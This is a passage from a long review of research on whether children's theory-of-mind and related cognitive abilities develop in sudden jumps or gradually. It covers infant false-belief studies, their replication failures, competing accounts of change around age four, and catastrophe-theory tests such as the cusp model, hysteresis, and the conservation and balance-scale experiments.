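and that the five tasks have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. She reaches a 50% chance of passing them at 28, 38, 48, 58 and 68 months. If a researcher tests many such children every year, their average score will be about 1.5 tasks at three, 2.5 at four and 3.5 at five. The tasks come in a reliable order, and scores rise year after year, although there is only one ability and it never speeds up or changes in kind.

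The choice of tasks also matters. Peterson and colleagues point out that many other tasks could measure what preschoolers understand about minds, and that the original scale uses a small set that forms a strict order. Five well-spaced tasks will make development look like five steps, while twenty tasks with difficulties in between would make it look much more like a slope.

The reversed order in China and Iran counts against the simplest version of this model, in which children everywhere have one growing ability and each task has a fixed difficulty. If that version were right, the order would be the same everywhere. Either experience makes particular tasks easier or harder, or the tasks draw on more than one ability. Neither possibility requires any ability to grow in jumps.

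A finer scale can at least show whether scores rise evenly with age. *Non-linearities in Theory-of-Mind Development* (2017) reports on 324 Dutch children aged 3 to 11 who answered questions about illustrated stories, scored out of 110. Average scores levelled off at around 56 months and dipped between 72 and 78 months. But each child took the test only once, so the dip doesn't show that any child got worse.

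### When does one step depend on another?

Many psychologists use "sequence" to mean more than that one task is easier than another. According to *Non-linearities in Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman and Liu think children's early insights broaden into the later ones. On this view, a child needs the early insight to reach the next. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that the order is generally accepted but that it is uncertain whether each stage is causally necessary.

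The order in which children reach milestones can rule out that one insight depends on another more easily than it can prove it. If more children in Beijing pass the knowledge-access task than the diverse-beliefs task, some of them must pass the first and fail the second. American children show the opposite order, so some of them must pass diverse beliefs and fail knowledge access. Unless the tasks are misleading, neither insight is a precondition for the other.

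Flynn and colleagues also used order to ask whether understanding minds improves self-control or depends on it. They favoured the second theory because inhibition came first in most of the children. The result counts against the idea that children need to understand false beliefs before they can hold back a response. But inhibition might come first simply because it is easier to acquire, or because its test was easier.

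Training experiments can test whether one milestone depends on another. If false belief depends on knowledge access, teaching children about knowledge access should help them with false belief later, and teaching them about false belief should achieve little until they understand knowledge access. Wellman and Peterson (2013), in *Deafness, Thought-Bubbles and Theory of Mind Development*, trained deaf children using pictures of thought bubbles that show what a character believes. The study had 43 children, including two control groups. The trained children improved on both false belief and the broader scale. This suggests that the insights are connected, but practice in thinking about minds might help with all of them at once. Training that improved one particular later step and no others would be better evidence of dependence.

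In *Knowledge before belief* (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue that the idea of knowledge is more basic than the idea of belief and doesn't depend on it. Part of their case is that children attribute knowledge to people earlier than they attribute beliefs. Philosophers often define knowledge as a kind of true belief, which suggests instead that a child must understand belief before she can understand knowledge.

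The American and Australian results seem to contradict this, since children there pass diverse beliefs before knowledge access. Defenders of the argument can reply that children can pass the diverse-beliefs task without any idea of belief, because the adult tells them where the character thinks the cat is and they only have to name that place. But knowledge access has a similar weakness. A child can pass it by following the rule that people who haven't looked don't know, and may still have no idea what knowledge is.

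## Do children understand false beliefs before they can say so?

The tasks described so far require a child to understand an adult's question and choose an answer. Infants can't do this, so researchers have tried to infer what infants expect from where they look. Some have concluded that 15-month-olds already expect people to act on mistaken beliefs, more than two years before most children pass a spoken false-belief task. If they are right, children's scores rise at around age four for some reason other than acquiring this ability.

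### What infants look at

Infants tend to look longer at things they didn't expect. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, used this tendency to build a change-of-location task without words. An infant watches a woman put a toy in one of two boxes. The toy moves to the other box while she is away, and she comes back and reaches into one of the boxes. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy, as if they had expected her to reach where she had left it. Baillargeon tested several dozen 15-month-olds, according to the University of Illinois' *Bright Babies* (2005).

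Anticipatory looking measures where a child looks just before someone acts. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* (Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues, 2020) used a version in which a cartoon character watches a car drive from one garage to another. Two doors light up, one above each garage, and three seconds later the character opens the door above the car. A child who has understood this should look at that door before it opens. In the test, the car turns round and leaves the scene while a ringing phone distracts the character. The researchers then record whether the child looks at the door above the garage where the character still thinks the car is. Because the car has gone, the child doesn't have to resist looking at its real location.

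Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra published the best-known positive result with this method in 2007. According to Buttelmann (2009), the children they tested were 25 months old, whereas in an earlier looking experiment only children of at least 35 months seemed to anticipate what a mistaken character would do.

Other researchers watched what toddlers did. In an experiment by David Buttelmann and his colleagues, a man tried to open the box where he had left a toy that had since been moved. Toddlers helped him find the toy if he had been away when it moved, but not if he had watched. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers saw characters open boxes for someone who wanted a toy. If the characters hadn't seen the toy move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be. The toddlers seemed to give that character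 credit for trying to help.

### Repeating the experiments

By 2010 the evidence that infants understand false beliefs looked strong. Scott (2010) listed positive results from infants aged 13 to 25 months, in tests of beliefs about several different things. Then other laboratories began to repeat the experiments, and many didn't get the same results.

Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds on four measures and could not replicate the earlier results with anticipatory looking or with a task in which the child interacts with an adult. Hernik, Kampis and colleagues (2022), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju, & Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children with the original videos, and two of the original researchers took part. Zimmer's dissertation on early theory of mind lists this replication among several studies in which children did not reliably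 look ahead even in the practice trials, where no character had a false belief. If children don't predict what a well-informed character will do, their looking can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

In some studies, children looked at the right place when the character's belief was true but showed no preference when it was false. Perhaps they realised that the character didn't know where the object was, without working out what the character believed. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that a child could pass some of the infant tasks just by keeping track of who knows and who doesn't.

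*Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children's Sensitivity to False Beliefs* (Huang and Liu, 2024) offers two explanations for the failed replications. The early ability may be weak or nonexistent, or the methods may be bad at detecting it. Huang and Liu tried to improve the method by telling five- and six-year-olds what the character could and couldn't see, but this helped only slightly. Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018) object to treating every failed replication as a mistake, since the original results aren't more trustworthy just because they came first. They asked researchers on both sides to run one large study together.

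### A bear, a mouse and 521 toddlers

ManyBabies 2 is that kind of study, a collaboration between dozens of laboratories that includes researchers who had succeeded with the infant tasks and others who had failed. The researchers first tested something simpler than false belief, whether toddlers aged 18 to 27 months expect a character who knows something to act differently from one who doesn't.

The full manuscript, included in Zimmer's dissertation, describes videos in which a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel that forks towards two boxes. The mouse hides in one box and later switches to the other. The bear either sees the switch or is away when it happens. The bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer looks at. If toddlers take account of what the bear knows, they should look more at the exit leading to the mouse when the bear saw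 the mouse move.

Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, published the results as a preprint, which had not yet passed peer review. The averages from their statistical model, where 50% means no preference between the exits, come to about:

| Share of looking time on the mouse's exit | The bear knows where the mouse is | The bear doesn't know |
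|---|---|---|
| 703 adults | 58% | 38% |
| 521 toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults did what the researchers predicted, but the toddlers did the reverse, looking at the mouse's exit more when the bear did not know the mouse was there. The Bayes factor for a difference between the toddlers' two conditions was 21, which is strong evidence of an effect opposite to the predicted one. The older toddlers did not clearly do better than the younger ones.

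The researchers suspect that the videos were too demanding. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between it and the bear about 2.5 times on average, compared with about 1.3 times for toddlers, who mostly watched the mouse. A toddler who never checked on the bear couldn't know what it had seen. Other experiments suggest that children this young distinguish knowledge from ignorance, so it would be premature to conclude that they can't. But the project had hoped to show that the method works before using it to test false beliefs, and it hasn't shown this for toddlers. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds and how to study them* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a decade of ManyBabies projects that some weaknesses in these methods will remain however many infants take part.

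### Do the same children do well later?

If infants' looks and preschoolers' answers reflect the same understanding, children who do well on one might do well on the other. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues tested this by giving 14- and 18-month-olds looking-time tasks on false belief and on people's goals, then testing them again at four or five. Among 42 children with usable results on both the infant and the later spoken false-belief tests, the correlation between the two scores was −0.18, not reliably different from zero. The infant scores didn't predict later anticipatory looking either.

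Their second experiment used different tests. At 18 months, 66 infants did one task in which they helped a mistaken adult and another about what an adult had and hadn't seen. When the children were nearly five, they took Wellman and Liu's five-task scale, and their parents filled in questionnaires. Again, there was no link between the early and later results. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues think this counts against the idea that one concept of belief persists from infancy.

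They support that conclusion only weakly. In the first experiment the infants spent 55% of their looking time on the supposedly surprising ending, which is not reliably more than half, so the test may have measured very little. Two noisy tests will correlate poorly even if they measure the same thing:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the tests, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. The observed correlation would then be about 0.21, and researchers would need around 175 children for an 80% chance of detecting it.

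The reasoning also has a problem. If every healthy infant understands false beliefs, then infants' scores differ because some are more attentive or less tired than others, and there is no reason for this to predict who passes a spoken test years later. Earlier studies found some links, but inconsistently. In one, anticipatory looking at 18 months predicted performance on the change-of-location task at age four but not on the unexpected-contents task.

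### Three accounts of what changes at four

Josef Perner, Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children's concept of belief really changes in the preschool years. In Gopnik and Wellman's version, a child has a simple theory of why people act, notices that people sometimes do things the theory can't explain, and eventually replaces it with a new one. Scores would then rise at around four because the ability itself changes. The account is compatible with fast or slow change, since a child might adopt the new theory quickly once she has seen enough, or go back and forth between the two for months.

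Rhodes and Brandone (2014), in *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words*, set out the best evidence for this account. They point out that children move through the steps of Wellman and Liu's scale in order, benefit from training, and pass earlier if they hear more talk about thoughts and feelings. Each of these findings would be hard to explain if children were only waiting for better memory or self-control.

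The main objection to the view that children first acquire the concept of belief at four comes from experiments suggesting that 15-month-olds already have it. Supporters of the view reply that infants may follow a simple rule, such as that people look for things where they last saw them, without any idea of belief. Rhodes and Brandone thought in 2014 that this reply was becoming less convincing as positive results accumulated from very different methods. Failed replications since then have made it more convincing again.

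Alan Leslie and Renée Baillargeon hold that children understand false beliefs early, but that limited processing capacity keeps them from showing it. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016) describes Leslie's version. When a child thinks about what someone else believes, her mind produces more than one candidate, and a selection process picks one. The default is the child's own belief, because people's beliefs are usually true. To answer a false-belief question correctly, she has to inhibit this default, which a three-year-old often can't do. On this account, her scores might jump at age four without a jump in her concept of belief.

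The infant results are both the best evidence for Leslie's account and its weakest point. The account also has trouble explaining an experiment by Rhodes and Brandone, who asked 47 three-year-olds to let an experimenter back into a room. There were two doors, each next to a box of the same colour. The experimenter left a toy caterpillar in the red box and went out. For some of the children, a second experimenter then suggested a trick, and together they moved the caterpillar to the blue box. When the doorbell rang, these children tended to open the red door, which suggests they expected the first experimenter to return for the toy where she had left it. But when asked where she thought the caterpillar was, they tended to answer with its real location. Both responses required the child to remember the same events and to resist the toy's real location, so poor memory or inhibition alone can't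 explain why only the spoken answers tended to be wrong. Defenders of Leslie's account could still reply that the spoken question added another difficulty, for instance if the children misunderstood what the adult was asking.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill argue that people have two systems for tracking what others believe. One develops early, works fast and automatically, and remains active in adults. The other develops later and is slow and flexible, and children need it to answer questions about beliefs. On this account, children gain the second system at around four, when they already have some understanding of beliefs from the first. The early system should continue unchanged, and a child who does well on tasks that use one system needn't do well on tasks that use the other.

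Some results fit the idea that looking tasks and spoken tasks rely on separate systems. In one study that Poulin-Dubois and colleagues describe, three- and four-year-olds both passed an anticipatory-looking task, but only the four-year-olds passed the spoken ones. Huang and Liu cite studies in which autistic people did as well as others on spoken tasks but worse on looking tasks, although Zimmer regards the research on autism as inconsistent. The main objection is that two tests will also seem unrelated if one of them doesn't work. Until researchers can reliably replicate the infant results, the lack of a correlation between the two kinds of task is poor evidence for a second system. Another study, however, found that three- and four-year-olds' looking predicted their spoken answers.

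The claim that infants understand false beliefs is still unproven. The caterpillar experiment is better evidence for a smaller claim, that three-year-olds can sometimes act on someone's false belief before they can state it. The ability would then appear months, and perhaps not years, before the spoken answer. But this was a single small study, with only 26 of its 47 children in the false-belief condition.

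### The five-year-olds who get the easy question wrong

Researchers often include a version of the change-of-location task in which nobody is mistaken. Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to the drawer, so he should look in the drawer. Three-year-olds usually get this right, but children tend to start getting it wrong at about four, just as they begin to pass the false-belief version. *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems in the true belief task?* (Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy, 2022) reports that performance recovers only between the ages of about seven and ten.

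They favour a pragmatic explanation, based on how children interpret the adult's purpose in asking. Everyone in the room knows where the chocolate is and that Maxi saw it move. People also tend to ask what someone "thinks" when that person might be wrong. A three-year-old takes the question literally and answers correctly, but a five-year-old has begun to consider why people say things, so she suspects a trick and gives the wrong answer.

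The rival explanation is that these children don't understand beliefs yet. Zimmer's dissertation mentions a rule, associated with William Fabricius among others, that people who don't know something will get it wrong. A child who follows this rule will pass the false-belief task. She reasons that Maxi didn't see the chocolate being moved, so he doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place, which must be the cupboard if there are only two places. If the child also assumes that Maxi stops knowing where the chocolate is once it is out of sight, she will expect him to look in the wrong place even when he watched the move.

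If the pragmatic explanation is right, children understand false beliefs at four and the easy question is misleading. If the rival explanation is right, children succeed at four without really understanding false beliefs, and that understanding comes some years later.

Experiments with different wording favour the pragmatic explanation. Schidelko and colleagues report that the dip disappears if the researcher uses less trivial language or none at all, which shouldn't help a child who has no concept of belief. With three hiding places, a child following the rule has two wrong places to choose from, so should answer correctly only half the time. Some children in Baker and colleagues' three-place study did pass about half the time, but the inconsistent children who also heard true-belief stories did well on those, which doesn't fit the rule.

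The rule may still influence people who fully understand beliefs. In the bear and mouse videos, adults looked longer at the empty side when the bear didn't know where the mouse was, although an uninformed bear is as likely to choose the correct side as the empty one.

Nobody has yet explained why children recover on the true-belief task. Schidelko and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 232 children aged six to ten. In the first, children who were better at thinking about beliefs about beliefs did better on the task, but this result didn't replicate in the other two.

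### How a hidden ability can seem to jump

Leslie's account shows how a score can shoot up without any jump underneath. Suppose that a child already understands false beliefs but needs a certain amount of inhibition to say so. Her inhibition grows by one unit a month, and it also varies from day to day. If the daily variation follows a bell-like curve (the logistic distribution) with a spread of *s* units, her chance of passing follows the same S-shaped curve as before, with

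*k* = 1 / *s*

and the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 × *s* months. If *s* is 0.25, she goes from usually failing to usually passing in little more than a month. If *s* is 5, it takes 22 months. Her inhibition grows at the same steady rate in both cases, and her understanding of belief doesn't change at all. So a sudden rise on a test can mean that an obstacle to showing an ability has gone, while the ability itself grew earlier.

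Researchers can check whether an obstacle in a test is hiding an ability by testing the same ability with a different obstacle. If children pass the new test a year earlier, the later rise on the original test probably reflects its obstacle. If they fail every version until the same age, the ability itself is more likely to be new, although all the versions might share an obstacle that nobody has noticed. Wellman and colleagues found that making spoken tasks easier doesn't bring young three-year-olds reliably above chance. Tests based on actions and looks may have lower obstacles, but they have other problems.

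An ability that appears early need not develop gradually. In *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, Leslie (2005) suggested that the findings on 15-month-olds, if correct, support the idea of a specialised brain mechanism that matures during the second year. Such a mechanism could mature quickly or slowly. Most of Baker and colleagues' records were inconclusive even with about 20 trials per child, and each toddler in ManyBabies 2 saw only two test trials, which reveal almost nothing about how suddenly she changed.

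## What evidence would show a real jump in development?

A child's score can rise suddenly because researchers test her rarely, because the test gives no partial credit, or because an obstacle to the right answer has gone. To show that she jumped from one stable state to another, researchers need signs other than speed. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, took a list of such signs from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in conditions can cause sudden changes in behaviour. For example, water heats up steadily, then turns to steam at a particular temperature.

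### The cusp model

The catastrophe model that psychologists use most is the cusp. It describes one behaviour, *x*, which might be a child's score on a scale from consistently wrong (negative) to consistently right (positive). Two conditions, *a* and *b*, change slowly and affect *x*. At any moment *x* moves at the speed

*a* + *bx* − *x*³

and it settles where the speed is zero, which is where

*x*³ − *bx* − *a* = 0

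Suppose that *b* is 3 and *a* is 0. Three values of *x* solve the equation: −1.73, 0 and 1.73. If something nudges *x* from 0 up to 0.5, its speed becomes 1.375, and it keeps rising until it reaches 1.73. A nudge down to −0.5 sends it to −1.73. At 0, *x* is like a ball balanced on a hill between two valleys, where the slightest push makes it roll into one of them.

Now keep *b* at 3 and let *a* rise slowly from −3. At first *x* creeps upwards, from −2.10 to −1.73 and then towards −1. When *a* reaches 2, the equation becomes

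(*x* + 1)²(*x* − 2) = 0

The valley at −1 has just flattened out, and the only other solution is 2. As *a* rises past 2, *x* therefore jumps from −1 to 2. If *a* then falls back below 2, *x* stays in the upper valley until *a* falls past −2, then jumps from 1 to −2.

If *b* is −1, there is only one valley, and *x* has a single resting place for each value of *a*:

| *a* | *x* when *b* = 3 and *a* is rising | *x* when *b* = 3 and *a* is falling | *x* when *b* = −1 |
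|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 | −1.21 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 | −0.68 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 1.21 |

With *b* at −1, *x* passes through every value between its start and its end, even if *a* goes from −3 to 3 in a second. If *a* stopped halfway, *x* would settle halfway. With *b* at 3, *x* can never settle between −1 and 1, however slowly *a* changes. A change is a jump rather than a fast slope if there are intermediate values where *x* cannot settle, so a jump can take some time, as boiling does.

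The mathematician Christopher Zeeman illustrated the cusp in 1976 with a dog that feels both fear and rage. Here *a* is how far rage exceeds fear, and *b* is their combined strength. A dog that feels little of either can change gradually from mild retreat to mild threat. A dog that is both terrified and furious will either flee or attack, and once it attacks, it may continue after much of its anger has gone.

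### Eight signs of a jump

Robert Gilmore derived eight catastrophe flags in 1981. Five of them occur where the model has two valleys, which for *b* = 3 means that *a* is between −2 and 2. These include the sudden jump and bimodality, which occurs because individuals in the same conditions can be in either valley. Another is the inaccessible region in the middle, where *x* can't settle, so few individuals should have scores there. Hysteresis is also a flag, and means that *x* jumps up at one point and down at a different one.

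The fifth is divergence, in which a tiny early difference leads to a large one later. Two children with *b* at −1 have almost the same score if *a* is slightly above 0 for one and slightly below 0 for the other. If *b* then rises to 3 for both, the first child's score ends up near 1.73 and the second's near −1.73.

The other three flags can appear before the jump, as the valley flattens. After a small nudge, *x* returns to its resting place at the rate

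*r* = 3*x*² − *b*

When *r* is small, *x* recovers slowly, which is called critical slowing down. A small change in *a* also moves *x* further (divergence of linear response), and repeated random disturbances spread its scores more widely (anomalous variance). All three effects grow in proportion to 1/*r*. On the lower branch with *b* = 3, *r* falls from 6 when *a* is 0 to about 0.6 when *a* is 1.97, so each effect becomes about ten times as strong.

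Psychologists can look for most of the flags in children, but continuous change can imitate many of them:

| Flag | How to look for it in children | Can continuous change imitate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Test each child often and see whether a step fits her scores better than a slope | Yes, if the rise is shorter than the time between tests |
| Bimodality | Plot many children's scores on a test with many questions | Yes, because few children are halfway up a steep slope at any time |
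| Inaccessible region | Look for missing middle scores, and check whether any child stays in the middle | Yes in a single test, but less easily if no child ever stays there |
| Hysteresis | Make the task gradually easier and then harder, and note where the answers switch | Not through speed alone, but learning during the test can |
| Divergence | See whether a second condition, such as better testing conditions, drives high and low scores apart | Yes, if that condition makes the slope steeper |
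| Anomalous variance | Repeat questions, and count changed answers and unusual strategies | Yes, near the middle of a slope |
| Divergence of linear response | Give children brief training and see who changes most | Yes, on a steep slope |
| Critical slowing down | Disturb a child's usual way of answering and measure how long she takes to recover | Yes, on a steep slope |

Test scores can be bimodal, with one low peak and one high peak, even when every child improves continuously. Suppose that each child takes four months to climb from 10% to 90% correct, but that children start climbing at very different ages. If researchers test children spread evenly over a 48-month age range that contains all their climbs, only about one in 12 will be partway up. The rest will score near the bottom or the top, which creates the two peaks.

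Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, accept that bimodality and sudden jumps do little to distinguish a catastrophe from an acceleration. They regard anomalous variance, hysteresis and divergence, and probably the last two flags in the table, as unique to catastrophe models. The cusp equation is a reason for more caution. If *b* is −0.1, there is only one valley and *x* never jumps. But *x* takes over 40 times longer to recover in the middle, where *a* is 0 and *r* is 0.1, than further up, where *a* is 2 and *r* is about 4.7. Slow recovery, strong responses and varied scores can therefore accompany a steep but continuous change.

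Hysteresis is harder to imitate, but also harder to test for. Researchers can't make a child younger again, so they need some other condition that they can raise and lower. They have to change it slowly, because if *x* lags behind *a*, it will seem to switch at different points even when there is only one valley. Random disturbances can also hide real hysteresis by knocking *x* into the deeper valley early. In the extreme case, known as the Maxwell convention, *x* switches at the same point in both directions, as a gradual response would.

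Van der Maas and Molenaar therefore want researchers to look for several flags together. Each imitation in the table needs its own explanation, so one simple process of gradual growth is unlikely to produce all the flags.

### Tests of conservation

Conservation is the understanding that the amount of something stays the same when its shape changes. Piaget tested it by pouring water into a narrower glass. As with false belief, young children consistently give the same wrong answer rather than guessing, so they could be in a distinct stable state.

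In 1970 Peter Bentler published conservation scores for 560 children aged four to eight. Most scored near the bottom or the top. Bentler took this as evidence against Piaget's stages, because he expected a third peak for children who partly understood. Van der Maas and Molenaar reply that children in transition don't have their own stable way of answering, so Piaget's theory should predict two peaks.

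In their cusp model, a child's growing mental capacity competes with the pull of the glasses' misleading appearance. A child guesses when both are weak, is consistently wrong when only the pull of appearance is strong, and is consistently right when only her capacity is strong. When both are strong, either way of answering can be stable, and she may jump from one to the other. This choice of conditions is tentative, but most of the flags can be tested without knowing what *a* and *b* are.

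To follow individual children, van der Maas and Molenaar put a computer in each of four classrooms. Over seven months, 101 children aged six to ten took the same conservation test 11 times. Some questions showed equal amounts of water ending up at different heights, and others showed unequal amounts ending up at the same height, so a child couldn't do well by always answering "equal". In an earlier study, 79 of 94 children fell into the same category on a longer version of the test as they did in the usual interview.

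Thirty-one children used both the wrong height-based rule and the right one during the study, and 24 of them improved sharply between two sessions about three weeks apart. The researchers aligned these 24 records at the point of improvement and compared a single step with a straight upward trend. The step explained the scores far better, and the trend added almost nothing. But aligning the records this way favours a step, and a straight line would also fit a steep curve poorly. The clearest case of a jump was a child who changed during a pause of about 30 seconds in the middle of a session. Van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledge that the other records could reflect a rapid acceleration.

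The evidence for anomalous variance was mixed. Children in transition gave some inconsistent answers when questions were repeated, but children who guessed or used irrelevant strategies gave more. Switching back and forth between answers didn't distinguish the transitional children either, but the unusual strategy of answering "equal" to everything did. It appeared in 27 test sessions, 15 of which came from children in transition, and seven of these children used it just before they began to answer correctly. They may have discovered that pouring doesn't change the amount and then applied the discovery too widely.

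The researchers looked for hysteresis with 65 children and a ball of clay. An experimenter rolled the clay into a sausage 10 cm long, then lengthened it to 20, 40 and 80 cm, and then shortened it in the same steps. At each length, the child compared its weight with that of another ball. Forty-three children were right every time, and only 11 response patterns looked like hysteresis or a jump. In one test, one child changed her answer at a greater length when the clay was being lengthened than when it was being shortened, as hysteresis predicts, but she showed the reverse when tested again. A computer version with water produced four hysteresis patterns and two jumps among 80 children. Van der Maas and Molenaar call the clay results inconclusive.

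### The balance scale

A better hysteresis test came from the balance scale, another of Piaget's tasks. A child sees a scale locked in place with weights on both arms, then predicts which side would go down if it were released. The psychologist Robert Siegler described children's answers using a series of rules. Under Rule I, a child considers only the number of weights. Under Rule II, she also considers their distance from the middle, but only if both sides have the same number of weights.

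Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, tested 314 children aged six to ten in one experiment and 302 in another. They looked for five flags and found four: bimodality, an inaccessible region, a sudden jump and hysteresis. They concluded that the evidence strongly supports a discontinuity between the two rules.

Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, examined the first experiment in detail. To test for hysteresis, Jansen and van der Maas gave children nine pictures with equal weights on both sides. The difference in distance grew from one to five steps and then shrank again, so it became easier and then harder to notice. Seven children began to use distance as the difference grew and stopped only when it had become smaller than it was when they began. Another 26 began to use distance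 and never stopped. In a control series, the difference stayed the same and only the shade of the weights changed. No child showed hysteresis there, but nine began to use distance and never stopped, so some of the 26 may have changed their answers just from seeing similar pictures repeatedly.

Jansen and van der Maas tested divergence by putting either one or five weights on each side. They expected five weights to make the number of weights more noticeable and so push scores further apart, but it made no difference. This could mean that the cusp model is wrong, or that the number of weights doesn't correspond to *b*.

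Schapiro and McClelland doubted that the other four flags required a jump. They used an artificial neural network that learned gradually from many examples of balance scales, and tested it after each round of training. The original network produced two-peaked scores but no hysteresis or jump patterns. They then added random variation to its processing and let its attention to weight and distance shift during a test in response to its own answers. With these changes, the network produced both:

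| Pattern over the nine pictures | 314 children | 1,680 network tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses distance | 32% | 29% |
| Always uses distance | 32% | 51% |
| Starts using distance and never stops (jump) | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Starts, then stops at a smaller difference (hysteresis) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Starts and stops at the same difference | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Other patterns or missing answers | 22% | 7% |

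A supporter of the cusp model could reply that the network's attention rule is a feedback loop. Each answer makes the network more likely to answer the same way again, which might create two temporary stable states. But the network's knowledge before each test had grown gradually. Hysteresis within one test session is therefore weak evidence that a child's understanding jumped over months or years.

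Schapiro and McClelland also compared children's scores before and after the hysteresis test. Consistent use of Rule I would give a score of one, and consistent use of Rule II would give four. Of the children who scored one before the test and then improved, 57% moved to two or three instead of four, which doesn't look like a clean switch between rules. But a few children changed more abruptly than the network usually did. The balance scale results fit a jump, but they don't rule out a gradual account for most children.

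Learning may be abrupt or gradual even within one kind of task. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, studied how people learned a new pattern of coordinated movement. Whether they learned it abruptly or gradually depended on how much it competed with their existing tendencies. This fits the cusp model, in which change is smooth when conflict is weak but sudden when it is strong.

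### Criticisms of catastrophe theory

Zeeman applied catastrophe theory to many subjects in the 1970s but rarely tested his models rigorously. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann objected that many applications in the social sciences used behaviours that nobody could measure on a continuous scale. A dog either attacks or flees, so observers naturally see two kinds of behaviour.

Van der Maas and Molenaar reply that a conservation test has many questions of varying difficulty, so total scores can take a range of values. If the answers were independent, the totals would form a single peak. But this assumes the children have similar chances of answering correctly. A sample that mixes beginners with children who have mastered the task can produce two peaks even if every child learns gradually. The reply answers the complaint about measurement, but it doesn't show that the two peaks come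 from a jump.

Changing the measurement scale can also change the number of peaks in the same data, as Hartelman and Molenaar show in *Detection of developmental transitions*. For example, replacing each score *x* with *x* + *x*³ spreads out scores near 1 and −1 four times as much as scores near 0, which can flatten two peaks into one. The number of stable states stays the same, so counting the peaks in a histogram can give the wrong number.

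Researchers also risk finding a cusp in data that don't contain one. Hartelman and Molenaar point out that if researchers can stretch and bend their scales freely, they can fit a cusp perfectly to points on a straight line. If they allow only simple changes of scale, they may reject a straight line in favour of the cusp when an S-shaped curve would fit just as well. One older method couldn't distinguish data generated by a catastrophe model from pure noise.

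Hartelman and Molenaar designed a test to address these problems and applied it to 721 answers from the classroom conservation study. Children had to predict how high the water would be in a wider or narrower glass, so they could give partly right answers. The test smooths the data, then measures how much more smoothing it takes to merge the separate clusters of answers into one. For comparison, it generates artificial data from a model that is just short of having two stable states. The clusters in the real data were harder to merge than those in 87% of the artificial data sets.

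Hartelman and Molenaar call this a strong indication of a transition at around age seven. That claim seems too strong, because 13% of the data sets without a transition had clusters at least as persistent as those in the real data. The test also used age in place of the unknown conditions *a* and *b*, and analysed how answers varied with age across the group rather than how each child changed.

A more general criticism is that the cusp describes a change without explaining it. *b* might stand for a conflict between appearances and reasoning, but the equation doesn't show what happens in the child's mind. Supporters can reply that such a description is useful when nobody knows the mechanism, since most flags require only records of behaviour. But the strongest flag, hysteresis, requires researchers to find a condition that drives the change.

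### Looking for hidden states

Newer statistical methods test some of the flags without fitting the whole cusp equation. A mixture model assumes that each child is in one of several hidden states, each with its own chance of a right answer. Researchers use it to estimate how many children are in each state and to test whether two states explain the scores better than one. Latent class analysis does much the same with patterns of answers. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (Jansen and van der Maas, 1997) used it to test which rules children follow on the balance scale.

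In *It's a Catastrophe! Testing dynamics between competing cognitive states*, Visser and Speekenbrink (2014) applied a mixture model to 779 people who answered four questions about distance on the balance scale. Most got either none right (202 people) or all four (449). The best model had two states, with a 5% chance of a right answer in one and 95% in the other. It fitted much better than a model in which the chance of a right answer rose smoothly with age.

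But the smooth model was a weak comparison, because it gave everyone of the same age the same chance of answering correctly. A gradual model in which people of the same age differ in ability would be a fairer one. The two-state model also predicts that about ten people would get exactly two questions right, but 31 did. A small group may have been between the two states.

Researchers can also use mixture models to test for divergence, in which the two states move apart as some condition changes. In one example, people who were more involved in politics held more extreme attitudes in both directions, but the two-state model was only slightly better than the one-state model.

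A hidden Markov model also includes the chance of moving between states from one answer to the next, so it can test for hysteresis. Visser and Speekenbrink used one to analyse the answers of a person who had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. The experimenter gradually changed the reward from favouring speed to favouring accuracy, and back. On a scale from 0 (all reward for speed) to 1 (all reward for accuracy), the person tended to switch from fast guessing to careful answers at 0.46, but back to guessing only at 0.21. This is strong evidence of hysteresis, but getting it took over 400 trials with one person.

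These methods still require assumptions about the states. Schapiro and McClelland object that latent class analysis assumes that children belong to a small number of separate classes, when whether they do is part of what researchers want to find out. They also found that technical choices could change the results for the balance scale task. So the best test would compare a hidden-state model with a good gradual model, using many answers from each child.

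### Has anyone tested false belief this way?

No study seems to have tested false belief for the full set of flags, though some results resemble individual flags. In the sandbox task, most preschoolers pointed near one of two places, but this could come from mixing different children. In the monthly studies, many children's answers went back and forth, which could also happen partway through a gradual change.

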